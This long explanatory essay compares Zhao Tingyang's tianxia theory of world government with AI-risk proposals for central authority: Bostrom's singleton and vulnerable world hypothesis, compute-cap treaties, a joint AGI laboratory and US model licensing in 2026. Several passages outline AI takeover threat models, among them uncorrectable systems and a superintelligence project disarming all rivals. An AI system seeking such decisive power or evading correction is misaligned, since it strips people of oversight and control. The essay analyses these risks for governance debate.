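# Tianxia and Proposals for a World Authority over Dangerous AI

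## What tianxia means and why it meets the debate on AI risk

Tianxia (天下) is an old Chinese term for the whole world as one political and moral space. It literally means "under the sky" or "under heaven", and English writers usually translate it as "all under heaven". For most of Chinese history the term came with a claim that one sovereign at the centre had authority over everyone under the sky. Since the early 2000s the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang has drawn on the Chinese classics to rebuild it as a theory of world government. His "tianxia system" is a world constitution with its own institutions, which would stand above the existing states. Some writers on AI risk, starting from the technology, have reached a conclusion that sounds much like his. They argue that humanity may need a single authority able to stop anyone, anywhere, from building or using the most dangerous systems.

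### The word and the Zhou order

Tianxia never had one fixed meaning. In *'Thinking through the world'* (2022), an article on tianxia and higher education, Yang and Chen survey thinkers before 221 BCE and find at least eleven meanings, including the supreme power, all human beings, the people's welfare and routine business. In *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (2009), Zhao uses three: the land under the sky, the shared choice of all peoples (what they agree on "in their hearts"), and a political system for the world. Zhao thinks a world in the full sense needs all three at once, and that humanity currently has only the land.

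The political use of tianxia goes back to the Zhou dynasty (about 1046 to 256 BCE). In Zhao's telling, the Zhou were a small people, probably fewer than 70,000, who joined with several allied tribes to overthrow the Shang, a power of more than a million. They then had to lead about a thousand culturally different tribes, some of them much stronger than the Zhou. Force could not hold these tribes together for long, so the Zhou leaders looked for an arrangement that the others would accept because they benefited from it.

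The Zhou also had to explain why Heaven had let the Shang fall. They appealed to the Mandate of Heaven, the idea that Heaven entrusts rule to a virtuous man and takes it away from his descendants if they prove unworthy. *Xi Jinping et le problème du Ciel* (Graziani, 2026) traces this idea to their victory of about 1045 BCE.

In Zhao's reconstruction, the king directly ruled only a royal domain, about twice the size of a large subordinate state and four times the size of a medium one. The many subordinate states around it ran their own economies and kept their own customs. The centre settled quarrels between them, controlled shared rivers and minerals, decided which rulers were legitimate, and sent punitive expeditions against any state that broke the common law. The states owed it contributions in proportion to what they produced. Ordinary people could move and work where they liked.

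The balance of military force matters most for the rest of this report. The king had six divisions, a large state three, a medium state two and a small state one. He could beat any single state, but two large ones together could match him. Zhao thinks this balance was deliberate. In his account, the threat of revolt kept the centre from becoming oppressive, and a centre that abused its position lost its right to rule.

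The Zhou order was also supposed to include everyone. Any people at peace with the members could join, and in principle nobody was foreign by nature. But the Zhou kings actually governed an area smaller than modern China.

The Zhou system failed because, Zhao writes, the centre's limited power could not cope with the ambitions of the strongest states. Effective Zhou rule lasted about 275 of the dynasty's eight hundred years, and in 221 BCE the state of Qin, having annexed its rivals, founded a centralised empire. In a November 2019 debate on his work in Berlin, later published in Chinese in *Berlin debates* (Zhao, Feger and colleagues), Zhao said that the first emperor had originally meant to restore the Zhou system. His minister Li Si dissuaded him, arguing that a centralised state, though smaller than a world with no outside, would give its ruler more actual power than the lord of tianxia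 ever had. This history is a problem for anybody who wants a world authority too weak to oppress, because the Zhou centre was weak enough to be fairly safe but too weak to keep the peace.

Scholars dispute how much of this happened. Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, objected at the same debate that the sources are too thin to reconstruct an age of tianxia, which looks more like a Confucian ideal. In his review of Zhao's *All under Heaven*, the historian Peter Zarrow (2025) objects that Chinese writers distinguished the civilized from the barbarian for centuries, and that this was still a boundary even though it shifted. Koreans and Vietnamese scarcely thought of themselves as insiders, despite all their contact with China. Zarrow concludes that tianxia in history is best understood as an instrument of power that made empire look normal.

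### Zhao Tingyang and the failed world

Under the emperors, the word remained a name for what a dynasty won or lost. It went out of fashion around 1900, after many Chinese intellectuals came to blame it for the country's weakness before the Western powers. *‘Thinking through the world’* reports a count of newspapers, treatises and textbooks in which its use fell after 1900 while that of *guojia*, "state", rose quickly. Its return a century later owes a great deal to Zhao, who published his first papers on the subject in 2003 and a book in 2005. Zhao was born in Guangdong in 1961 and is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Zhao Tingyang*, a short profile of him as a 2018–19 fellow, his theory tries to get beyond Samuel Huntington and Immanuel Kant.

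Zhao explained in Berlin why he takes up Kant and Huntington. He had long trusted Kant's theory of perpetual peace, but decided that it could not withstand the challenge from Huntington, the American political scientist who argued in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations. Zhao thinks Kant's peace works among states that already have similar values, religions and political systems, and that Huntington's conflicts break out where that similarity is missing. His other reason is that international politics has failed by its own standards. He describes it as a set of hostile strategies (deterrence, sanctions, intervention, the balance of power, war) that has never resolved a deep conflict.

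In 2009 Zhao listed Huntington's "clash of civilizations" among the American-made illusions that justify American leadership of the world, but ten years later he credited the same theory with defeating Kant. The two statements are consistent if Zhao thinks civilizations clash under present arrangements but need not, which is how Zarrow reads him.

Zhao calls those present arrangements a "failed world". Diplomats use the term "failed state" for a country whose government has collapsed, and Zhao applies the idea to the world as a whole. Since no institution stands above the states, each of them bargains for itself, and even a well-run country has to live with the results: "No country could possibly be successful in a failed world." In his view, the United Nations does not change this, because it is a place where states negotiate and has no power over them. He calls it an agora without a polis,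 a public square with no city around it.

Less friendly readers see another motive. Hopwood-Phillips (2025), in *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong*, describes Chinese scholars in the late 1990s who used Huntington's thesis against the American-led order, hoping to make room for an alternative. Graziani finds the word in official Chinese phrasing too, and thinks its users tolerate a fair amount of incoherence because it is useful to them. Zarrow accepts that some tianxia talk is a cover for Chinese expansion but says flatly that Zhao's is not. That seems the fairest reading of Zhao, though it doesn't settle what others might do with his theory.

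### Judging politics from the world's standpoint

Zhao's remedy starts with a change of standpoint, which he illustrates with an old story. A man of the state of Jing lost his bow and did not look for it, reasoning that another man of Jing would find it. Confucius said it would be better to leave out "Jing" and say that a man lost a bow and a man found it. The Daoist sage Laozi wanted to leave out "man" as well.

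The story shows what "world-first" means. Whether the lost bow is a loss depends on whose standpoint one takes, and Zhao wants people to judge political questions from the widest one. He says modern Western thought starts with individuals, moves up to communities and then nation-states, and stops there, while the Chinese classics begin with tianxia and work down through the state to the family. A policy that serves a country's own voters may therefore still be wrong from the world's standpoint. Zhao's stock example is a democracy that dominates weaker countries abroad. He also argues that order has to come first at the world level, because a family is not safe in a state that has fallen apart and a state is not safe in a disordered world.

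Zhao would keep states in charge of domestic affairs and add a layer above them for world-scale problems such as nuclear weapons, climate change and AI.

The obvious difficulty is that somebody has to say what the world's interest is. Robin Celikates, a philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, raised this with Zhao in *Berlin debates*. He argued that deciding what counts as the common good of humanity, or as harmony, is itself a political fight, and that defining them in advance does not avoid that fight. Zhao's closest answer is a voting scheme in which the public chooses options and committees of experts approve or veto them.

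Zhao also often uses the word "relational". A person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else, and Zhao argues that the neighbour's character depends on the relationship too. A neighbour treated as a friend will probably be friendly, but if treated badly he will seem like a different man. Zhao thinks there is no fixed essence that determines which he really is. In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, Zhao finds this idea in the Confucian virtue of *ren*, often translated as "benevolence", which on his reading means that a person exists as a person only in relation to others. He extends the idea to states and concludes that existence presupposes coexistence.

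A reader raised on individual rights will feel some unease at this point, and Hans Feger, who chaired the Berlin debate, explained why. He said that Kant's person is free because he gives himself the moral law, whereas the Confucian person gets his duties from his place among others, and the model of virtue is at the top of the state. According to Feger, this is how autocrats came to use Confucian ethics to keep themselves in power. Zhao conceded that traditional Chinese thought lacked a concept of individual autonomy, that the lack had brought China many disasters, and that a good society needs the concept. But he still denies that autonomy is a sufficient basis for a peaceful world.

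Three concepts, which Zhao calls constitutional, carry these ideas into the design of a tianxia system:

- No outside, or the internalisation of the world: the political order includes everyone, so that nobody is a foreigner or an external enemy.
- Relational rationality: reduce mutual hostility first, and pursue one's own gain second.
- Confucian improvement: a change counts as an improvement for one party only if every other party gains too.

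Zhao said in Berlin that the concept of tianxia came from the Zhou but the theory is his own invention. What exactly happened under the Zhou matters little to the theory, he said, because checking the past is work for historians. Ralph Weber of the University of Basel thought the theory treats tianxia both as something that once existed and as an ideal nobody has yet reached, so its defenders can shift between the two as needed. Weber has a point. If the theory is a reinvention, the Zhou centuries can supply design ideas, but nobody can also cite them as a successful trial of world government.

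### Where the AI debate comes in

Writers on AI risk have three main fears. One is losing control of systems more capable than people, whose aims nobody intended and which nobody can correct or switch off. Another is misuse, as when a small group uses a capable system to design a pathogen. The third is an arms race, in which companies and governments skip precautions because each expects a rival to go ahead regardless. Many of these writers look to national laws and treaties, but others doubt that separate states can cope. A government can regulate the laboratories on its own soil but not those abroad, and if it holds its own back, it puts only itself at a disadvantage while the danger continues elsewhere. A single careless country might be enough to cause the worst outcomes. These doubts have led to interest in an authority above all states. Its extreme form is what the philosopher Nick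 Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

Zhao himself has linked tianxia to AI risk. According to *The Bostrom of China*, the ChinAI newsletter's summary of one of his essays, he treats superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to human existence and calls for a tianxia system as the political answer. He was more uneasy in Berlin. He said there that nobody can control advanced technology such as AI at the local level, so the world needs a system as large as the problem, but that he could also hear the footsteps of a new despotism that would rule by technology.

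Any authority strong enough to prevent an AI catastrophe could also become a catastrophe itself, with no other power left to resist it. Zhao offers an order that treats nobody as an enemy, a rule against gaining at others' expense, and an old doctrine under which bad rulers lose their right to rule. It is unclear whether these ideas would add any restraint on a world authority over AI, or any reason to accept one, beyond what the AI-risk proposals already provide, or whether tianxia is only a new name for the same concentration of power.

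## The singleton and the vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced the term "singleton" in 2002 and defined it more carefully three years later. In 2019 he added the vulnerable world hypothesis, which gives people a reason to want something like a singleton. A person can accept either idea and reject the other, because "singleton" describes a possible world order and the hypothesis is a claim about technology.

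### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as having one agency at the top with two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

The hardest condition for a singleton to meet is having the power to prevent threats. An agency that licensed every large data centre on Earth would not be a singleton if a big country could withdraw and nobody could stop it. The Zhou king would not have qualified, since two large states together could match his army. Bostrom adds that even a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

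The definition is otherwise very broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom even counts a moral code, such as one that requires its followers to favour each other. Once enough people had adopted such a code and could check on each other, the rest would find it in their own interest to join, and the code would end up steering the whole world without any government. A singleton could also contain many different independent people and groups, as a liberal democracy does, and they could elect the leaders who set its goals. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

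A singleton can be good or bad, and it can interfere in people's lives a little or a lot. Bostrom says all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each party has a reason not to. His examples are arms races, a future race to colonise space that burns up its resources, evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes, and extreme inequality. The inequality example is odd because he has in mind a state or small group that gets a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else, and he admits that this group might itself become a singleton. His point is that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

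A large disadvantage, for Bostrom, is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. When a state ruins its economy today, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology eventually reaches it, and reformers can point to a country where things work better. None of these corrections operates inside a bad singleton, and a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping different societies going within it, but it would have to be good in the first place. He also mentions extra bureaucracy and the risk of war if one country tries to create a singleton by force.

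The "singleton hypothesis" is a forecast that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 Bostrom thought this was more likely true than not, mainly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence because it has not yet produced a top level with the two powers. The two most ambitious attempts he cites, the League of Nations and the United Nations, never had either power.

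### The urn of inventions

Bostrom later made the case for wanting more authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

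Bostrom illustrates the idea with an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could keep quiet, but other physicists would soon have the same idea. The government could close physics departments, but the expelled students would try to work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, police raid private homes, and people are executed on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

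The hypothesis generalises from this story. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, as a share of population. The default condition is the world as we know it, and it has three features:

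- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- Limited global governance: no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

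He then sorts the ways a world like this could be devastated. In "easy nukes" (his Type-1), destruction becomes easy enough for the residual to cause it, even if no one person could ruin civilization alone. If an ordinary person could build a bomb big enough for a city, hundreds of people would probably each destroy one independently. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The more harm a technology can do, the less easy it has to be to use to pose this threat. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but civilization probably wouldn't survive if the same five could in that time make a pathogen that kills billions.

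"Safe first strike" (Type-2a) is about powerful states. During the Cold War, submarines carrying missiles meant that neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed in return. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have annihilated the other and suffered fairly little damage itself. Each side would then have had a reason to attack out of fear that the other would. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in this class, since a cautious developer may lose its lead to a reckless one.

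"Worse global warming" (Type-2b) needs no powerful actor. If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the same ordinary decisions to drive and burn coal could cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Bostrom also includes bad luck (Type-0), in which a technology has a hidden flaw that even careful, well-coordinated people miss. His example is a physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter". Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but in 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo bomb and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

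### Four ways out

Bostrom's remedies follow from his wording of the hypothesis. He predicts devastation if technology keeps developing and all three features persist. The possible remedies are therefore to restrict the technology, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance.

Bostrom quickly rejects stopping technology in general, because it would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing particular dangerous lines of work while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, since it makes bombs easier to build. This policy can delay the danger, but it isn't a lasting solution where attack stays easier than defence.

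Changing people's motives looks like a weak safeguard. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a black-ball technology would require. It might take one, a thousand or a million, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders, the risk falls by about 5 to 10 per cent, which fits his estimate. He is more hopeful about changing motives where only a few states matter, because the option of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

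That leaves policing and governance. Policing would deal with most cases like "easy nukes", if states could watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. It does little about "safe first strike", where the states themselves are the danger. For that case Bostrom wants an authority that can order all states to dismantle their weapons and can inspect them, perhaps while keeping a nuclear arsenal of its own. A pathogen that could kill billions would need both remedies. A state that refused to watch its citizens, even out of respect for privacy, would put everybody at risk, and Bostrom calls it a "delinquent member of the international community".

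Bostrom acknowledges that, under the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. Someone who accepts the hypothesis therefore has a reason to want an extremely powerful authority, but would need a separate argument to think it rightful.

### The high-tech panopticon

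Bostrom also describes what "extremely effective" policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it and may ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Both software and human supervisors watch the officers.

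Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the system cost about $140 per person per year. With the population of 2019, that is a little over a trillion dollars, which is under 1 per cent of output if one adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and slightly over if one does not. He thinks the system might even pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But the $140 is an assumption about how far costs could fall, and he doesn't derive it from any estimate of what the equipment or staff would cost.

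He expects people would accept such a system, and even harsher measures, once they were frightened enough. He writes that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Bostrom said that some people accuse him of advocating the tag, though he had chosen its name to stress how Orwellian it was. He said his gut feeling was with "the punks" who resist the state, but on reflection he was agnostic about whether so much transparency would make the future better.

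### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

The 2019 paper stops well short of recommending stronger surveillance and global governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He calls the vulnerability a "pro tanto" reason for such measures, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and says its weight is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he thinks they are well known, and he warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that they are weak.

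Bostrom suggests starting with modest measures: background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, stricter checks on customers who buy biotechnology supplies, and a few monitored companies that make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own DNA-making machine.

Still, the critics who read more into the paper have some grounds for doing so. In its opening summary for policymakers, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions like "easy nukes" would require worldwide surveillance in real time, in some cases before the invention arrives. He also argues against waiting, because the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament during decades of visible nuclear threat, and a biological discovery might leave only days to react. He therefore considers building the surveillance system early and keeping it on standby. He admits that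 this is "turnkey totalitarianism" and that building it brings a risk even if nobody intends to use it. To lower the risk, he suggests a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system runs and each sees only what it needs. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. He presents these ideas as possibilities, and nobody has shown that the safeguards would hold against the people who run the system.

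### Is the danger real, and is the cure worse?

Robin Hanson, an economist who generally admires Bostrom's work, responded in November 2018, a year before the journal version came out. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he doubts that technology is putting more destruction within reach of small groups. He says people often claim this about guns, germs and hacking, but he has never seen a data series that shows such a trend. He quotes Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had looked at the lethality of weapons through history. Sandberg found that the theoretical killing power of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that a Kalashnikov and a nuclear weapon have about the same killing power per dollar. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

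Bostrom fairly replies that a black ball would be a sudden jump. If Szilard's bomb had needed only a battery, no earlier data series would have given warning. But if no trend in past harm can count against the hypothesis, then past harm cannot support it either, and the case for it depends mostly on how plausible the urn seems. Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law. In other unlikely but terrible scenarios, too much governance causes the disaster, and he complains that Bostrom looks for new advantages of governance without looking equally hard for new drawbacks. *Beware Competent World Govt*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, describes some. A world government might rot, or it might be very competent and pursue the wrong goals, such as keeping itself in power and its residents comfortable while civilization shrinks towards extinction.

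The defence of liberal institutions starts from the point that governments often don't use the power they have to solve problems. Many could abolish their fossil-fuel subsidies tomorrow and don't, because only the people who gain from them are organised. A world government would have interest groups too. Bostrom calls a ban on the destructive use of a black-ball technology a trivial matter once effective global governance exists, but this assumes an authority that wants the right thing. A liberal would rather rely on many independent researchers, companies and governments, who can correct each other's mistakes and may find a defence, such as a vaccine, before ubiquitous surveillance becomes necessary. Bostrom can reply that a defence also has to be put in place, and that a vaccine must reach almost everyone while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

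Other writers share the concern about correction. The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states have trouble with succession. They must expose their future leaders to the outside world or fall behind their rivals, and the exposure weakens the leaders' faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no outside world, so Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic sign of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking can lead. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the chance that researchers on human extinction will recommend remedies that do more harm than good.

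In *Singleton*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) argues that a world government would reduce most of the large dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, but that a stable global tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential catastrophe. The comparison therefore depends on how likely such a tyranny is. He finds his rough reading of history mildly reassuring, because dictatorships have not been very stable and severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But those dictatorships had neighbours, and he wonders whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have fallen if their people had had nowhere to flee. A fair test would require a large, modern, isolated democracy, and there has never been one. A reader of his post added that a world state would only turn wars between countries into conflicts between groups inside one country.

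Bostrom supplied much of this case in 2005, when he listed the corrections that a bad singleton would lack. In a note to the 2019 paper, he imagines regimes that kill much of their own population because AI police can crush any revolt and robots can replace the workers. He thinks automation would also usually weaken the rulers' motive for such killing, by making them rich enough to keep everybody comfortable. Even so, he has described an authority that could cause the kind of devastation it was meant to prevent.

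### Looking into the urn first

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, accepts most of Bostrom's framework but argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the urn metaphor is misleading because inventions are not random draws. Each invention depends on others, he argues, so researchers could map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and find the black balls before anybody draws them. He compares this to the way a car mechanic can find a fault by knowing roughly which groups of parts do what, without a full description of every part. The aerospace industry, for example, already has methods for ranking technologies under uncertainty. Ćirković answers the objection that the whole space is too complicated to map by pointing out that experts have often called things impossible shortly before somebody did them, though he concedes that this doesn't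 prove the map feasible.

Ćirković also proposes that totalitarianism turns a significant share of the apocalyptic residual against humanity, so a surveillance state could create some of the people it exists to catch. His example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is believable.

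Neither proposal replaces policing and governance. A map of the most dangerous inventions would itself be dangerous, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can raise the risk by spreading such information. Stopping every country from exploring the marked branches would also raise the same coordination problem. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction (the "apocalyptic residual") would remove only a small part of the risk. The map still seems worth having, because it would give some idea of whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true before anyone builds a panopticon on the assumption that it is.

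### Bostrom's position in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's recent work on AI doesn't call for a world authority. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) within a framework set by government, with shareholders from many countries. The proposal is close to the present arrangement, and he says he offers it for comparison with other options, without a very high level of conviction. In a 2026 interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he said that if Chinese investors own shares in American AI companies and American investors own shares in Chinese ones, each side gains something when the other succeeds, and the race becomes a little less dangerous. He also said that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit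 off" from a vulnerability that could destroy civilization.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers when to build superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive now, who will all die without some medical breakthrough. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, described this as an argument for accelerationism that he found abhorrent, and said it shocked those who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom's introduction to the online version says, however, that the paper leaves out other important factors, including the interests of future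 generations, which he had planned to treat separately.

None of this means Bostrom has withdrawn the hypothesis. In the podcast he guessed that if there is a black ball, it will probably come from AI of intermediate ability, such as a tool for designing biological weapons, before superintelligence arrives. He also thought the world would most likely become a singleton through the transition to advanced AI, either because one party gains enough power to impose itself or because the technology makes agreement easier. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how one party might gain that power. The first project to reach superintelligence could automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and keep anyone else from building a rival system. Forethought calls this speculative but plausible. If it happened, the world would have a single authority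 before any vote on creating one, and the project's leaders would decide whether to give up any of their power.

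## Proposals to put frontier AI under central control

If one company or government could gain unmatched power by building superintelligence first, the others have a reason to act before that happens. Governments could ban it by treaty or set up one international laboratory to build it for everyone. The leading state could instead let its own companies go ahead while it decides, model by model, who may use the results. All three plans put frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, under central control, but they differ greatly in what the controller would control.

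### A treaty that halts training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

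Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their draft therefore limits computing power, which inspectors can count. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories make.

Under the draft, every member country would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴,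 so a cluster small enough to avoid inspection could not break the ban quickly.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the treaty. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Before a run above 10²² operations could start, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve it in writing.

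A country that broke the rules would face sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of its chips or military strikes on its data centres. Countries that never signed would face the same treatment. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice but would have to hand over or disable its large clusters, and the other members could still attack it if it started building superintelligence.

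The draft limits the powers it grants. Inspectors could make at most 20 "challenge" inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) per country each year. Emergency changes to the thresholds would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. A state that used force would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not annex territory.

These limits are much weaker for the two countries at the top. The council can amend the treaty by consensus, without a vote of the other members. A challenge inspection also needs consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of itself. The main restraint on each is the other. Both would run their own verification with their intelligence services, and Scher and colleagues mention that they could even install kill switches in each other's chips. In Zhou terms, the two largest states would be king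 together, and it is hard to see who could resist them if they agreed. If they stopped cooperating, the treaty would probably collapse, so the arrangement would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

Other versions give more of the work to an agency. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a similar ban two years earlier and left the enforcement agency to later negotiations. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Chips would report their use to this agency. It would agree limits with the member states and could lower those limits as training methods improved.

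### One laboratory for the world

Scher and colleagues include a development project that the whole world can monitor among the possible conditions for lifting their halt. Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis had described a similar project in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support it, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, while companies could continue to make narrow systems for particular tasks.

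A joint laboratory would need much the same monitoring as the treaty, since its members would still have to find anyone else's large clusters. But the dangerous systems would exist, in one place. Supporters often compare the laboratory to CERN, the European centre for particle physics, but the comparison is too favourable, because CERN publishes its results, nobody could use them to conquer a country, and other physicists are free to build their own accelerators.

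Hausenloy and his co-authors do not address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible or what exact rules would enforce it. The main limit on the controller is therefore that several governments share the laboratory. This might work well while they disagree enough to watch each other. But if the host government or the laboratory's own managers took it over, the other members would have no comparable AI of their own, because they had agreed not to build it.

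### Licensing by the leading state

The United States came close to a licensing system for AI in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had made a breakthrough in cybersecurity, which also made it a hacking risk. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on the subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are "covered". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

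Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its public version. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described this as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

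The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank and a firm opponent of the administration, but its article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of any legal check. The government finished its framework in early August and did not publish it. Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions*, which notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, or whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments.

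The American executive therefore decides, and it examines finished models, whereas the treaty would count chips. The order contains no penalty, but the export controls supplied one, since a company that loses its customers overnight has a strong reason to cooperate next time. Very little limits the executive's power. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Conner wants Congress to require public disclosure and judicial review, and perhaps to give itself the power to override a restriction. Those reforms would help American companies and voters, but foreign users who lost Fable in June would still have no say.

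### Watching data centres instead of people

None of these plans needs anything like Bostrom's freedom tag. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably know where the large AI data centres are. Even if the list included a few thousand sites, inspectors would learn what certain machines were computing, but not what people did at home. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips partly because very few individuals own that many.

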